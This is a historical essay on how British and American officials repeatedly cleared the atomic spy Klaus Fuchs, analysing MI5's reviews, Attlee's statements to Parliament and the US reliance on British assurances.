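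The least certain assumption is that the Gestapo accused 40 per cent of the refugees who were not communists. If it accused everybody, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the report is no evidence either way. If it accused only 10 per cent of the non-communists, the ratio is 8 and the report alone raises the chance that Fuchs was a communist to 67 per cent. An officer could have asked the chief constable how many of the German-speaking scientists in Bristol's physics department the consul had denounced. The department had taken in so many that Britain interned eight of its members in 1940, according to the historian Christopher Laucht, whom Coldspur quotes. The officer could have disregarded the report if the consul had denounced them all, but needed to take it seriously if the consul had denounced only Fuchs.

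### Would a communist spy?

Fuchs's barrister, Derek Curtis-Bennett, argued at the trial that any communist who obtains information "will automatically and unhappily put his allegiance to the Communist idea first", and that the authorities should therefore have expected this of Fuchs. The plea was clever because it moved some of the blame from Fuchs to the people who had cleared him. However, it confuses two probabilities. Nearly all the atomic spies were communists or close to the party, but it does not follow that nearly all communists with access to secrets would become spies.

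Suppose, again for illustration, that one scientist in 500 on the project would pass secrets to the Soviet Union, and that nine in ten such scientists are communists, compared with one in twenty of the rest. Learning that a scientist is a communist then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.05, or 18. This raises the odds that he would spy from 1:499 to 18:499, a probability of about 3.5 per cent. A communist is therefore some 17 times as likely to spy as the average scientist, but about 28 communists in 29 would not do it.

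The officer was not certain that Fuchs was a communist, so for him the chance was lower still. It comes to about 1.2 per cent on the Gestapo report alone and about 3 per cent with Born's confirmation.

Born's story about Finland bears directly on this second inference, but it is weak evidence because many communists followed the party line on the Finnish war without ever considering espionage. If a future spy was twice as likely as another communist to defend the Soviet attack, the chance that a known communist who defended it would become a spy rises from 3.5 to 6.7 per cent. The trait that matters here is loyalty to Moscow, and hatred of Hitler, which is said to have reassured the tribunal, gives no information about it.

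Refusing Fuchs makes sense if the harm he could do as a spy, multiplied by the chance that he is one, exceeds the loss of his work. If that chance is 3 per cent, the harm must be at least 33 times the loss, and if it is 1.2 per cent, at least 85 times. Giving away the complete design of an atomic bomb seems likely to do at least 33 times as much harm. In May 1941 this was less clear, because nobody knew whether a bomb would work and Peierls needed a theorist at once. A reasonable officer could have cleared Fuchs for Birmingham even after hearing everything Born had to say, but would have had good reason to reconsider each time the work became more secret.

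### Attlee's statement to Parliament

Five days after a court sentenced Fuchs on 1 March 1950, Attlee defended MI5 in the House of Commons. Hansard (1950), the official record of parliamentary debates, gives his words on the Gestapo's allegation: "When the matter was looked into there was no support for it whatever." He added that proper inquiries at every stage of Fuchs's career had produced nothing against him.

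The Joint Committee's staff reprinted the whole statement in their 1951 study, but their findings do not fit it. They wrote that Britain had been unable to check the Gestapo reports, which is different from an inquiry finding them baseless. Shawcross's speech at the trial suggests how both accounts could have arisen. He said the investigations of 1940 and 1941 had found no link between Fuchs and British communists and had shown a man immersed in research. Officials had apparently looked for communist activity in Britain, and Attlee answered a claim about Germany by saying they had found none.

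According to West, the German party had told Fuchs to go abroad and finish his studies because it would need qualified people once Hitler had fallen. With those instructions, he had no need to join any political group in Britain, so a lack of membership there was a poor answer to the German police report.

MI5's files on Fuchs, public since 2003, do not justify Attlee's statement to Parliament either. The National Archives' summary of the first volume describes Fuchs as a communist and anti-Nazi agitator in Germany in the early 1930s. The summary was written after Fuchs confessed, so it confirms that the allegation was true but doesn't show that anyone at MI5 believed it in 1941. Attlee was also speaking after the confession, but he told Parliament only that inquiries had found no support for the allegation, and left out that it had been correct.

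Attlee also said that Fuchs's intimate friends "never had any suspicion". This was probably true if he meant suspicion of spying, and the shock among Fuchs's colleagues supports it. But Hansard records that on 11 May he told the House that nobody had had any reason to think Fuchs a communist, except for "a vague allegation by Nazis of a great many years before". If Born's and Mott's memories are even roughly accurate, that was false. It was also unsafe to say that no support for the allegation had appeared since the 1930s. British forces had occupied Kiel for a year before Fuchs joined Harwell, and Fuchs himself feared that they would find his dossier there. Attlee gave no sign that anyone had looked for it.

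Coldspur asserts that Percy Sillitoe and Dick White of MI5 lied to Attlee about Fuchs's communism to protect the service. It dates the lie to 1951, a year after the statement, which makes the claim less credible. Ministers certainly spoke on incomplete information. Viscount Jowitt, the Lord Chancellor, had told the House of Lords that there was no truth in certain press reports about the case, but according to Hansard he corrected himself on 5 April. Fuchs's name had appeared in a notebook belonging to a man questioned in the Canadian spy inquiry of 1946, and Canada had promptly shared the notebook with Britain. Jowitt explained that he had been "imperfectly informed". Hansard also shows that two weeks earlier, when an MP asked whether Canada had sent any warning about Fuchs in 1946, Attlee answered "No, Sir". That reply was just about defensible, since one name in a long list is hardly a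 warning.

The government had reasons to prefer an account in which nobody could have known about Fuchs's communism. *What's the Context?* describes how his arrest shook Anglo-American atomic co-operation, which American reluctance to share nuclear knowledge had already strained. At home, Attlee had just been re-elected with a tiny majority. Hansard records that when an MP asked on 9 March how a Communist Party member had passed screening, the Minister of Supply only referred him to Attlee's speech.

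Attlee's most sweeping claim was that without a totalitarian secret police "there was no means by which we could have found out about this man". He had a good case about the espionage. Ordinary vetting in 1941 could at best have raised the estimated chance that Fuchs would spy to a few per cent, and no professor's letter could have shown that he was meeting Soviet agents. But Attlee was wrong about the communism, because officials did not need a secret police to ask Fuchs's last employer, Max Born in Edinburgh, about his politics.

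## Repeated reviews that asked the wrong question about Fuchs

Between October 1940 and January 1944, British officials decided six times in Fuchs's favour. They released him from internment, cleared him for atomic work, made him a British subject, left him in his post after a review, let him leave for America and let him stay there. Most of the evidence comes from one MI5 file. *How atom spy slipped security net* (Reynolds, 2003) covered the file for the BBC when the National Archives released it, and Coldspur's *Roger Hollis in WWII* goes through its minutes date by date. The two accounts sometimes disagree about who wrote what.

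### From internment to Birmingham

Scientists started the process that led to Fuchs's release. Soon after he sailed for Canada on 3 July 1940, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, listed him among the scientists it wanted back urgently. Coldspur dates the official recommendation for his release to 14 October, and he landed at Liverpool in January 1941. As far as the evidence shows, officials asked whether he was useful but not what he believed. That did little harm, because release gave him no access to secrets and an immigration officer ruled that he could take no job without the Ministry of Labour's consent. The government also knew how to free a refugee physicist and still keep him away from the bomb. It released Herbert Fröhlich, a German-speaking physicist at Bristol, from internment in September 1940 and let him return to his university, but barred him from work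 on nuclear fission.

Peierls wanted Fuchs to work on the bomb, and had been corresponding with Born about a job for him since November 1940. Harris (2020), in *A critical mass of secrets*, describes the British project in the spring of 1941 as chronically short of resources, and notes that Peierls, a Jewish refugee, had more reason than most to fear a German bomb. Peierls needed a theorist to talk problems through with. Many British-born physicists had gone into radar, so a large share of the theorists still available were refugees.

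Peierls wrote to Fuchs before he had permission to employ him. When he asked for clearance, officials instructed Peierls "to tell him as little as possible", which was hardly practical because the two would work together daily and Peierls was hiring Fuchs to have someone to discuss the work with. Peierls wrote in his memoirs that Fuchs got full clearance "in due course" and started in May 1941, but the clearance did not come until October.

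MI5 began its inquiries on 9 August, more than two months after Fuchs had started work. Milicent Bagot, its specialist on communist refugees, wrote to the chief constable of Birmingham in the name of MI5's Director-General, David Petrie. She asked whether Fuchs had "come to notice on account of his political activities or associates". The chief constable answered that he had not, that Peierls vouched for him, and that Fuchs had promised to take only a "passive" interest in politics out of gratitude for British hospitality. The chief constable's reassurance therefore came from Fuchs himself and the man who wanted to employ him.

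Peierls knew more than that reply suggests. In a March 1950 memorandum, he wrote that he had known about Fuchs's connection with left-wing student organisations in Germany, and added that only the communist-controlled ones had actively opposed the Nazis. In 1969 he told an interviewer that Fuchs had been "mixed up with a Communist student organization". Perutz was therefore too generous when he said that Peierls had no idea. It is unclear whether Peierls kept this from the police or they never asked.

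Coldspur suspects that Peierls preferred to recruit communists, but the evidence for that is weak. Kassimeris and Price (2023), in *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’*, report that MI5 intercepted Peierls's letters for several months in 1947 and found nothing of interest. It is enough to suppose that he needed a theorist, liked Fuchs, and thought student politics under Hitler a poor reason to lose him. Peierls was probably an honest referee, but he had too much to gain from Fuchs's clearance.

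On the same day in August, Bagot also asked MI5's aliens division what its informants knew. Two months later, a source code-named Kaspar reported that Fuchs was "well-known in communist circles". This was probably the most valuable thing MI5 learned about Fuchs during the war, because it supported the Gestapo's allegation and apparently came from an independent source. Attlee later said that inquiries had found no support for the allegation, which is very hard to defend given Kaspar's report.

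D. Griffith, who was handling the case in Bagot's section, noted on 10 October that MI5 could no longer put off the Ministry of Aircraft Production. Joe Archer, an officer who dealt with the air force, gave final approval on 18 October. The inquiry had taken ten weeks. By then Fuchs had been at work for about five months and, if the dates in the Soviet file are right, had already delivered his first secrets.

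### Naturalisation and the reviews of 1943

MI5 spent five days on Fuchs's application to become a British subject. On 28 May 1942, a Mrs Wyllie in the section that checked credentials asked about him. Griffith replied two days later that there was no objection, and Wyllie told the Home Office this on 2 June. Coldspur elsewhere places the application in 1943, but the dates on these letters agree with the other sources.

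British nationality removed an obstacle for Fuchs that other foreign-born scientists still faced. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British project who had not become a British subject, could join Los Alamos in 1944 only because the authorities granted him a waiver. MI5 kept poor track of the change in Fuchs's status. As late as November 1943, Bagot recorded her surprise that he was a British subject.

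In January 1943 Daphne Bosanquet, a junior officer in Bagot's section, summarised what an informant, Kaspar, had said about Fuchs. Kaspar had reported that Fuchs took part in "the usual propagandist activities" without being prominent in them, and that people considered him a decent fellow. Coldspur thinks Kaspar had changed his account since 1941, but the two reports are compatible, since many decent people were well known in communist circles. Bosanquet also judged it unlikely that Fuchs was "in close touch with anyone of interest". According to Reynolds, she based this on a two-week check of his mail. Such a check might have caught a careless political organiser, but it was unlikely to catch a spy who met his courier in person and could arrange the next meeting then.

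Bosanquet returned to the case on 7 July, when she asked MI5's regional officer in Birmingham for his opinion. A week later she told him that Fuchs had been in his job for some years, apparently without causing trouble, and concluded, "I think we can safely let him continue in it". The reply came the next day, and its writer asked whether a man who had been described as "clever and dangerous" should have access to information of the highest secrecy. Such a man was unlikely to cause trouble, he wrote, but "might well be expected to be passing information to undesirable quarters".

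The MI5 officer who raised this objection described exactly what Fuchs was doing at the time. Reynolds identifies the officer as A. d'Arcy Hughes, while Coldspur names Captain Dykes, the regional officer to whom Bosanquet had written. Dykes seems more likely because Coldspur places the objection in a dated exchange with him, but Hughes may have written or signed the letter for the same office.

Bosanquet replied on 28 July that she had dealt with Fuchs's naturalisation herself and had found nothing to his detriment. She discounted the claim that he was a communist because it came from the German consulate, although Kaspar had reported much the same thing two years earlier. She also hinted that Peierls had testified to the importance of Fuchs's work, which was the design of a bomb. By 30 August she had concluded that nothing could be done. On 4 September Hugh Shillito, who was responsible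 for investigating Soviet espionage, agreed that Fuchs was not likely to be dangerous "in his present occupation". Haste does not explain this review, because it lasted eight weeks and Fuchs was already in his post.

### Why a quiet man looked safe

Reynolds counts at least four occasions on which someone raised questions about Fuchs, and finds that officials seriously examined only whether he was politically active in Britain. When they found that he was not, they assumed he was loyal.

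The question was a natural one for Bagot, Bosanquet and Griffith, who worked in F Division, MI5's counter-subversion branch. They usually dealt with the Communist Party of Great Britain, its propaganda and its influence in factories. In Bosanquet's letter, "trouble" meant agitation, and a communist who kept quiet did little harm of that kind.

Police forces had learned to look for the same thing. Roger Hollis, who led MI5's work on communism, toured several of them in the summer of 1941, lecturing on the subject. Coldspur's *Special Bulletin* describes the surviving transcript as a workmanlike account of how the British party operated that left out the Soviet intelligence services. Hollis had seen MI5's report on Walter Krivitsky, a Soviet defector who told MI5 about deeply placed agents in early 1940. His lectures would have helped police recognise a communist shop steward, but not a physicist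 who avoided party meetings.

A Soviet agent had good reason to keep out of politics, so political inactivity was very weak evidence of innocence. Suppose, for illustration, that MI5 had put the chance that Fuchs was a spy at 3 per cent, and that an inquiry into political activity cleared 99 of every 100 innocent refugees and 90 of every 100 spies. Passing it would multiply the odds that he was a spy by 90/99. Passing four such inquiries, even if each were independent of the others, would lower the chance only to about 2.1 per cent. Passing a single inquiry into whom he met, if it caught one spy in three and never accused an innocent person, would lower it slightly further, to 2.0 per cent. That inquiry would also have had a real chance of exposing him.

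MI5 was already interested in some of the people Fuchs met. Jürgen Kuczynski, a leading German communist in London, had introduced Fuchs to Soviet military intelligence. Bagot followed Kuczynski's movements, and MI5 intercepted his mail. Kuczynski's sister, Ursula Beurton, lived near Oxford and collected material from Fuchs. Shillito, the officer who agreed that Fuchs was harmless, had been interested in her since she arrived in 1941 and had written in 1942 that he doubted her husband's story.

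These connections were harder to make than they look in hindsight. Kuczynski knew many exiles, and following Fuchs on his days off would have taken several watchers. But MI5 could have started by asking whether anyone named in its own files was connected to a man with access to atomic secrets.

### America

On 18 November 1943 an officer in MI5's travel section, probably a Lieutenant Nesbitt, stamped "No objection" on a request to let Fuchs go to the United States. The request came from the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research (DSIR), which by then ran Tube Alloys. MI5 had received it only the day before, according to the journalist Chapman Pincher, whose account Coldspur summarises.

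Coldspur calls this approval a sham because, in its account, Fuchs had sailed a week earlier, on 11 November. Pincher dates his visa to 22 November and his arrival to 3 December. The crossing would not normally have taken three weeks, so a late November departure seems more likely. Even so, when Michael Serpell of F Division asked on 28 November how long Fuchs would be away, Fuchs was almost certainly already at sea. Major Garrett, in another branch of MI5, found that Fuchs had not been on the original list of travellers. On 8 December Michael Perrin of the DSIR confirmed that Fuchs was in America and would probably remain there.

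Perrin wrote again on 10 January 1944. Peierls wanted to keep Fuchs, the Americans were concerned about security, and Perrin urgently needed MI5's opinion. Garrett consulted his colleagues, and one of them sent him a note saying that Fuchs was "rather safer in America than in this country". Reynolds attributes the remark to Garrett. It is better attributed to David Clarke, the officer who watched the British Communist Party, because the note, which Coldspur quotes more fully, gives the opinion as his.

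Clarke's reasons were that Fuchs would be away from his English friends, would find it harder to meet communists, and would be "more roughly handled were he found out". The last reason shows that Clarke could imagine Fuchs doing something he would need to hide. But he assumed that the danger came from the people Fuchs associated with. Fuchs did not need to seek out American communists, because Soviet intelligence sent Harry Gold to meet him. According to Spartacus Educational, Gold reported after their first meeting that Fuchs had "obviously worked with our people before".

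Garrett replied to Perrin on 17 January that there was no objection to a longer stay. He wrote that Fuchs had "never been very active politically" and that recent reports supported Perrin's own good opinion of him. Garrett also advised against mentioning Fuchs's "proclivities" to the American authorities.

### How each approval supported the next

In each of these decisions, the officers relied on their colleagues' earlier clearance of Fuchs instead of assessing him afresh, and they counted his time in secret work as evidence that he could be trusted with more of it.

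| Decision | Time taken | What officials already had in his favour |
|---|---|---|
| Release, October 1940 | About three months | The Royal Society's request |
| Clearance, October 1941 | Ten weeks | Five months at work, and Peierls's word |
| MI5's consent to naturalisation, June 1942 | Five days | Clearance, which the same officer had handled |
| Review, July to September 1943 | Eight weeks | Two years in the post, and naturalisation |
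| Exit permit, November 1943 | Apparently a day | Nationality, and presumably the September review |
| Longer stay, January 1944 | One week | "Recent reports", and Perrin's good opinion |

Fuchs's record looked stronger with each review, but the reviews added very little new evidence. In 1941 MI5 asked the police about his politics and found nothing. In 1943 Bosanquet could say that nothing had emerged in two years, though hardly anyone had been looking. In 1944 Garrett cited MI5's file in support of Perrin's good opinion of Fuchs, but some of the file's favourable evidence came from Peierls, Perrin's colleague in the project.

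Refusing Fuchs clearance meanwhile became more disruptive. It would have been least disruptive in May 1941, before Fuchs started, when Peierls would have had to look for another theorist, but MI5 asked no hard questions then. By October, refusal would have removed a man who had been doing the work for five months and who would still have known what he had learned. By the summer of 1943, any replacement would have needed to catch up on two years of research, and in January 1944 MI5 would have had to recall a member of the British Mission and give the Americans a reason. The security risk also grew, since Fuchs learned more at every stage, but the officers could not see that risk, while the ministry reminded them how disruptive refusal would be.

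### Explanations for the leniency

Pincher argued in *Treachery* that Hollis was a Soviet agent who repeatedly secured Fuchs's clearance. Hollis took over F Division in the autumn of 1941 and later became head of MI5, so the allegation, if true, would explain a great deal. Reynolds also calls Hollis one of Fuchs's strongest supporters and quotes him as seeing nothing to suggest that Fuchs was likely to spy. Reynolds does not date the remark, and Coldspur's account of the wartime correspondence includes no such minute, so it may come from a later review.

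The file does not support Pincher's version. According to Coldspur, Hollis's name never appears in the 1941 clearance, which went out under Petrie's authority. Hollis was in a sanatorium with tuberculosis when MI5 approved the naturalisation, although Brinson and Dove credit him with the approval. Other officers wrote the 1943 and 1944 minutes that Pincher attributed to him. Coldspur adds that Hollis complained about the recruitment of communists to Tube Alloys and that the ministries overruled him. He could have given instructions that nobody wrote down, or someone could have removed papers later, but both suggestions rest on missing evidence.

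The wider case against Hollis is not much stronger. Margaret Thatcher told Parliament in 1981 that a first inquiry had found no evidence to incriminate him, though it had not conclusively proved his innocence, according to a press report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Lord Trend, a former Cabinet Secretary, then reviewed the investigations. According to Thatcher's statement, in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, he found that none of the leads identified Hollis as an agent and that Kim Philby or Anthony Blunt, both proven Soviet spies, could account for each of them. MI5's authorised historian, Christopher Andrew, quoted by Coldspur, calls the theory's supporters conspiracy theorists. The Institute of World Politics (2015), which held a public forum on the question in Washington, still considered it unresolved but described the evidence as largely circumstantial. The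 Fuchs file adds almost nothing to the case against Hollis, because around ten other officers worked on Fuchs's case and most of them reached the same answer without any visible help from Hollis.

Overwork is a better explanation. The whole of F Division had 29 staff at its peak in 1943. By that April Shillito was covering both communist refugees and Soviet espionage, and the Foreign Office had forbidden MI5 to penetrate Soviet official circles in London. Short staffing explains the two months that Bagot waited in 1941 and the brief mail check well, but it is a weaker explanation for the summer of 1943, when Bosanquet had time to write several letters about Fuchs and one more, to Born, would have taken very little time.

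Sympathy for refugees also played some part. Reynolds describes a more trusting time, and both Bosanquet and the Birmingham chief constable discounted the police report because of its source. But the same government had interned thousands of refugees and kept Fröhlich away from fission, so sympathy alone did not get anyone into the atomic project. Fuchs also had a professor who insisted that he was needed. Bosanquet, who concluded that nothing could be done, seems not to have expected to win an argument with the scientists.

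The ministries had given her grounds for that view. According to Coldspur, the Ministry of Aircraft Production admitted in 1941 that it had no qualms about recruiting a communist. That December MI5 objected to Engelbert Broda, an Austrian communist whom the DSIR wanted for atomic research at Cambridge. Sir Edward Appleton, the head of the department, replied that its needs "do override objections on security grounds", but promised to keep Broda off the more secret work. The department employed Broda, and by 1943 it had broken that promise. Bagot warned of a "definite risk" that he would pass on what he learned. She was probably right, since historians now suspect that he did.

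Kassimeris and Price conclude that wartime Britain cleared scientists it would have refused in peacetime, because winning the war came first. This seems the best single explanation of why officials accepted the risk, though not of why they misjudged it. A department that knowingly hires a communist can still limit what he sees or watch whom he meets. If MI5 had told the DSIR that Fuchs might be a spy, it could have pressed for such limits. Instead, it told Perrin that Fuchs was not very active politically.

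Ministers reconsidered the policy just as Fuchs was leaving. In June 1943 police had arrested Douglas Springhall, a Communist Party official, for obtaining secret documents from the Air Ministry. In October Clarke reported that dozens of party members were working in government institutions, many with access to the most secret information. He noted that departments, for reasons of secrecy, often did not tell MI5 what a person was working on. Hollis took the report to ministers and observed that senior officials agreed with restrictions in principle but found difficulties when their own departments were affected. In December Churchill approved the removal of communists from secret work, but gave the decisions to a special panel instead of MI5.

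The new policy would probably not have stopped Fuchs. It was aimed at members of the British Communist Party, which he had never joined as far as MI5 knew. Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, argued for the restrictions on 9 November but wanted to exempt any specialist a department needed so badly that keeping him was worth "any risk", and Peierls would have said that Fuchs was one.

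## Accepting Britain's word for its scientists

None of the doubts in MI5's file on Fuchs reached the US Army. General Groves had only a blanket British assurance that British security had cleared Fuchs and all his colleagues before they crossed the Atlantic. The Army relied on that assurance when it admitted Fuchs to the design work for a uranium separation plant at Oak Ridge, and later to Los Alamos. This was an accepted clearance, which a country grants without a new inquiry because another country has already cleared the person.

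### How the doubts dropped out

MI5 advised the DSIR, which ran Tube Alloys. The DSIR dealt with British offices in Washington, which dealt with Groves. At each stage, officials passed on a conclusion but withheld most of the reasons for it.

The largest omission was deliberate. Perrin's letter from the DSIR in January 1944 said the Americans were concerned about security, so the people who held Fuchs's file knew that the Americans had raised the matter, however vaguely. Garrett still advised, in words Reynolds quotes, that it "would not appear desirable" to tell the Americans about Fuchs's "proclivities".

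Garrett's reasons are not known. He probably thought Fuchs harmless and feared that a foreign army would make too much of a refugee's politics. He may also have wanted to spare the DSIR an argument. Either way, he expected the Americans to care, and his advice is hard to defend because an honest assurance most needs to include the facts that might change the other side's decision.

It is uncertain how much the British officials in Washington knew. The assurance to Groves came from the British Supply Mission in North America, and accounts of its wording differ. In one version, it said that British security had cleared every member of the British Mission before departure. The staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy describe written assurances that Fuchs, Nunn May and Pontecorvo were loyal and trustworthy. On the day of Fuchs's arrest, Groves said in a statement that the British government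 had vouched for Fuchs's "responsibility, discretion, and loyalty", as it had for all the others.

The narrow version of the British assurance was true, because MI5 had cleared Fuchs. The broader versions went further than MI5 had, since its officers had decided only that he could safely stay in his job, which is a weaker finding than that he was loyal. Either British officials strengthened the wording before it reached Groves, or the Americans later remembered a statement about procedure as an assurance of Fuchs's loyalty.

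The Army let Fuchs in before MI5 answered Perrin. Karl Cohen, who directed theoretical work on uranium separation at Columbia University, described that winter's meetings in a letter to the Joint Committee. On 22 December 1943 Fuchs attended a meeting chaired by Groves that reviewed the whole separation plant, including its pumps, valves and barriers. For every such visit, the Army's security officers issued a pass that specified whom he could see, the topics and the dates. They controlled his conversations closely but accepted London's word that he was trustworthy. Cohen insisted that no American had acted improperly, since Fuchs was "a fully accredited member of a British mission".

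| Who | What they knew about Fuchs | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|
| MI5, by January 1944 | The German police report, the informant's statement, its own officer's warning, and no sign of political activity in Britain | To the DSIR: no objection, and advice not to mention his "proclivities" |
| The DSIR, January 1944 | MI5's opinion, Peierls's wish to keep him and, if Garrett's advice reached Perrin, that his politics might trouble the Americans | To Washington: approval, apparently without the politics |
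| British offices in Washington | That MI5 had cleared him, and perhaps no more | To Groves: British security had cleared the whole Mission |
| Groves and Army security | The British assurance | To the laboratories: permission to admit him. To the FBI: his name |
| The FBI, March and August 1944 | His name, then his transfer to Los Alamos | Nothing, as far as is known |
| The US Atomic Energy Commission, November 1947 | His wartime clearance and a new British request | Another clearance |

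### Sovereignty, and a short interview with Rotblat

The Joint Committee's staff wrote that the Army did not ask about the evidence behind the assurances "because the United Kingdom is a sovereign nation". That was a good reason not to send American officers to Edinburgh to question Max Born, but the Army could still have asked the British to question him, or examined Fuchs itself when he was living in New York and working on an American secret. The Army usually gave recent arrivals from Axis countries a second, more thorough investigation. Fuchs did not get one because he came with the British Mission, though he probably would have if an American contractor had hired him directly.

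The staff also argued that nobody could have investigated Fuchs comprehensively, since he had spent most of his life in Germany. But he had a married sister, Kristel Heineman, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and her husband Robert had been a member of the Communist Party there. The FBI told the British this in September 1949. A brother-in-law's politics are weak evidence, and it is unclear when Robert belonged to the party or when the FBI found out. Still, an American officer could have looked into his membership without leaving the country, and would have known where to start if anyone had asked Fuchs to list his relatives.

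Groves had investigators he could send. In an interview published by Manhattan Project Voices, he recalled picking nearly 200 men for his own security force and said most of the officers were young lawyers. He had one of the men, a rich New Yorker, follow suspects around the city's nightclubs. Fuchs lived in New York for about eight months and met his Soviet courier there.

Groves still questioned a member of the British Mission when something about the man bothered him, despite Britain's sovereignty. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) discusses the case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had taken neither British nor American nationality. James Chadwick, the head of the Mission, intervened on Rotblat's behalf, but Groves insisted on seeing Rotblat before admitting him. Groves feared that people with no tie to either country would spread what they knew around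 the world after the war.

Groves's biographer Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's article, uses Groves's appointment book to date the interview to 8.30 on the morning of 25 February 1944. W. L. Webster, the British official in Washington who processed members of the Mission, brought Rotblat and another physicist to the office. The interview was brief, as Groves was on the telephone to New York by 8.45.

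Fifteen minutes could have revealed little about Rotblat and would have revealed nothing about Fuchs, who was reserved by nature and had been deceiving colleagues for two years. The comparison shows that Groves was looking at nationality, which was visible on paper. Rotblat had declined to change his nationality, so he faced more scrutiny than Fuchs, who had been a British subject for more than a year when he landed. Fuchs had sworn allegiance to the King while working for Soviet intelligence.

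Groves could also accept the people Britain sent without giving them full access, and he did so when they were plainly foreign. According to Wellerstein, he accepted several French scientists at British insistence but kept them in Canada and away from American data.

### The quarrel over co-operation

Norris adds that Groves "crossed swords" with Webster over background checks on certain members of the Mission, so Groves pressed the issue at least once before giving way. He probably gave way more because of the previous year's politics than because of any principle of sovereignty.

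After the Army took over the project in 1942, it imposed security rules so strict that almost all exchange with Britain stopped. According to *The British Mission*, an online history, the only real exchange left concerned heavy water and gaseous diffusion, the separation method Fuchs worked on. The change shocked the British, and Churchill took it up with Roosevelt. Brown calls Groves "Anglophobic" and says he persuaded Roosevelt and his scientific advisers to keep the exchange narrow. The British therefore saw security as Groves's way of shutting them out, and his strictness left him badly placed to raise a reasonable objection later. If he had demanded MI5's evidence on each scientist a few months after the Quebec Agreement, London could easily have taken it for a new attempt to evade the agreement, and Churchill could have complained to Roosevelt again.

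The project also wanted British scientists. The Joint Committee's staff reported that American scientists almost unanimously thought the bomb could not have been ready in time without their British and Canadian colleagues. Groves disagreed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he thought the British could supply skilled scientists but no vital or original knowledge. He took them because Roosevelt had promised to, which left him limited room to bargain over the terms.

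That argument applies better to the Mission as a whole than to Fuchs. The head of process development at Kellex, the company that designed the separation plant, told the Joint Committee that solving the theoretical problems Fuchs and his British colleagues studied in New York was helpful but not vital to the plant's success. Groves could have made Fuchs wait a month while he inquired about him, and the plant would have lost very little. By the time Fuchs reached Los Alamos, where he was more useful, he already knew how the plant worked.

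If the Americans had firmly asked Britain in 1943 for its reasons for vouching for its scientists, they might well have got an answer. The nearest test came in 1950, when the FBI asked to question Fuchs in prison. The Home Office refused, saying that no foreign police force had ever been allowed to do this, and in mid-April the American ambassador thought the refusal final. The State Department asked again. On 2 May the British offered an interview under five conditions, and ten days later they dropped the two that the FBI could not accept. Agents began questioning Fuchs in London on 20 May. The cases are not equivalent, because by 1950 Britain was embarrassed and Fuchs was a convicted spy. But Britain also had a reason to agree in 1943, when it was the side that badly wanted co-operation.

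### A name for the FBI

In early 1944 the FBI asked the Army who belonged to the British Mission. The Army supplied Fuchs's name on 28 March and told the bureau on 11 August that he was moving to Los Alamos. On 2 July 1946 it reported that he had left Montreal for England three days earlier. The Army never asked the FBI to investigate him or anyone else in the Mission, and under the agreement of April 1943 the FBI could not begin an investigation on its own.

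J. Edgar Hoover seems to have told Congress something different. A newspaper report of February 1950, *British Atomic Scientist Is Said To Have Given Russia Highly Secret Information*, gives Senator Brien McMahon's summary of Hoover's closed testimony, in which Hoover said the project had not told him at the time that Fuchs or a British atomic mission was in the country. The Army's dated notices are better evidence than a senator's summary of testimony given within days of the arrest, and they show that the FBI knew Fuchs was in the country, though it did not know about his past. Either McMahon misunderstood Hoover, or Hoover did not yet know what was in his own files.

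The move to Los Alamos should have prompted a new inquiry, since Fuchs was going from one part of the production effort to the design of the bomb. As far as the evidence shows, it led only to correspondence about staffing. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a July 1944 letter about the posting from Chadwick to Peierls, who had already gone to Los Alamos at Oppenheimer's request. Nineteen British scientists eventually worked there. Oppenheimer, quoted by the Joint Committee, wrote that even in areas where the British had no direct part they had "complete access to all information and all reports". Fuchs thus gained access to everything in the laboratory on the same assurance that had admitted him to meetings in New York.

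### The practice after the war

In November 1946, as he prepared to hand the project to the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), Groves wrote to its chairman, David Lilienthal, that he had cleared certain people despite "considerable doubt as to their character, associations, and absolute loyalty". He admitted that others had started work before their investigations were finished, and that adverse information had turned up later. The FBI knew about all such people who were still employed. Wellerstein, who prints the letter, reads it as an attempt to pass responsibility for them to Lilienthal.

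Fuchs had returned to Britain by then, but he would not have been on such a list anyway. Lansdale's officers had not investigated him, so he had a clean record in America, while the people they had investigated carried their doubtful records into peacetime.

Fuchs's record in London had grown worse. Michael Serpell of MI5 wrote in 1946 that Fuchs's quiet political behaviour "does not in the least alleviate the danger to security", according to Reynolds, but his colleagues ignored him. On 22 October 1947 the British scientific office in Washington asked the AEC to clear Fuchs for a visit. Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, cleared him on 7 November. Four days later Fuchs landed in New York for a conference at which the United States, Britain and Canada discussed how to apply their rules for releasing wartime atomic secrets. The AEC also let him visit the Argonne laboratory in Chicago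 for talks on unclassified science.

The wartime excuses for accepting Britain's word no longer applied. Germany had been defeated, and no weapon depended on Fuchs's calculations. More than a year earlier, British police had arrested Nunn May, another scientist whose loyalty Britain had vouched for. Since January 1947 the law had required the FBI to investigate everyone who was to have access to restricted atomic data, though people the Army had cleared could keep their access while the FBI prepared its reports. The FBI held that the AEC could rely on Fuchs's old clearance only if it asked for an investigation at once. The FBI found no sign that the AEC had submitted his name, and could recall no case in which the AEC had asked for an inquiry into a British or Canadian scientist.

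The AEC pointed out in February 1950 that the conference had covered only information the three countries already shared. This is a fair answer to the charge that the visit gave Fuchs new secrets, but it does not explain why nobody used the visit to check whether the secrets he already knew were safe. By September 1949 the FBI could tell the British that Fuchs's name appeared in a captured German list of communists and Soviet agents and in the notebook from the Canadian spy inquiry. A search in the autumn of 1947 might not have found both, but officials had held the notebook since 1946. Either one would have given the AEC grounds to ask London about him two years before codebreaking led investigators to him.

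Days after the arrest, FBI officials asked the AEC whether it still followed the Army's practice. Wilson replied that its policy was to accept British and Canadian investigations and clearances of their own people, "just as they accept ours". Reciprocity probably did the most to sustain the policy. If Washington had demanded the evidence on British scientists, London could have demanded it on American ones, and few American officials would have wanted to send MI5 the file on Oppenheimer. Accepting each other's clearances let both governments keep awkward decisions private.

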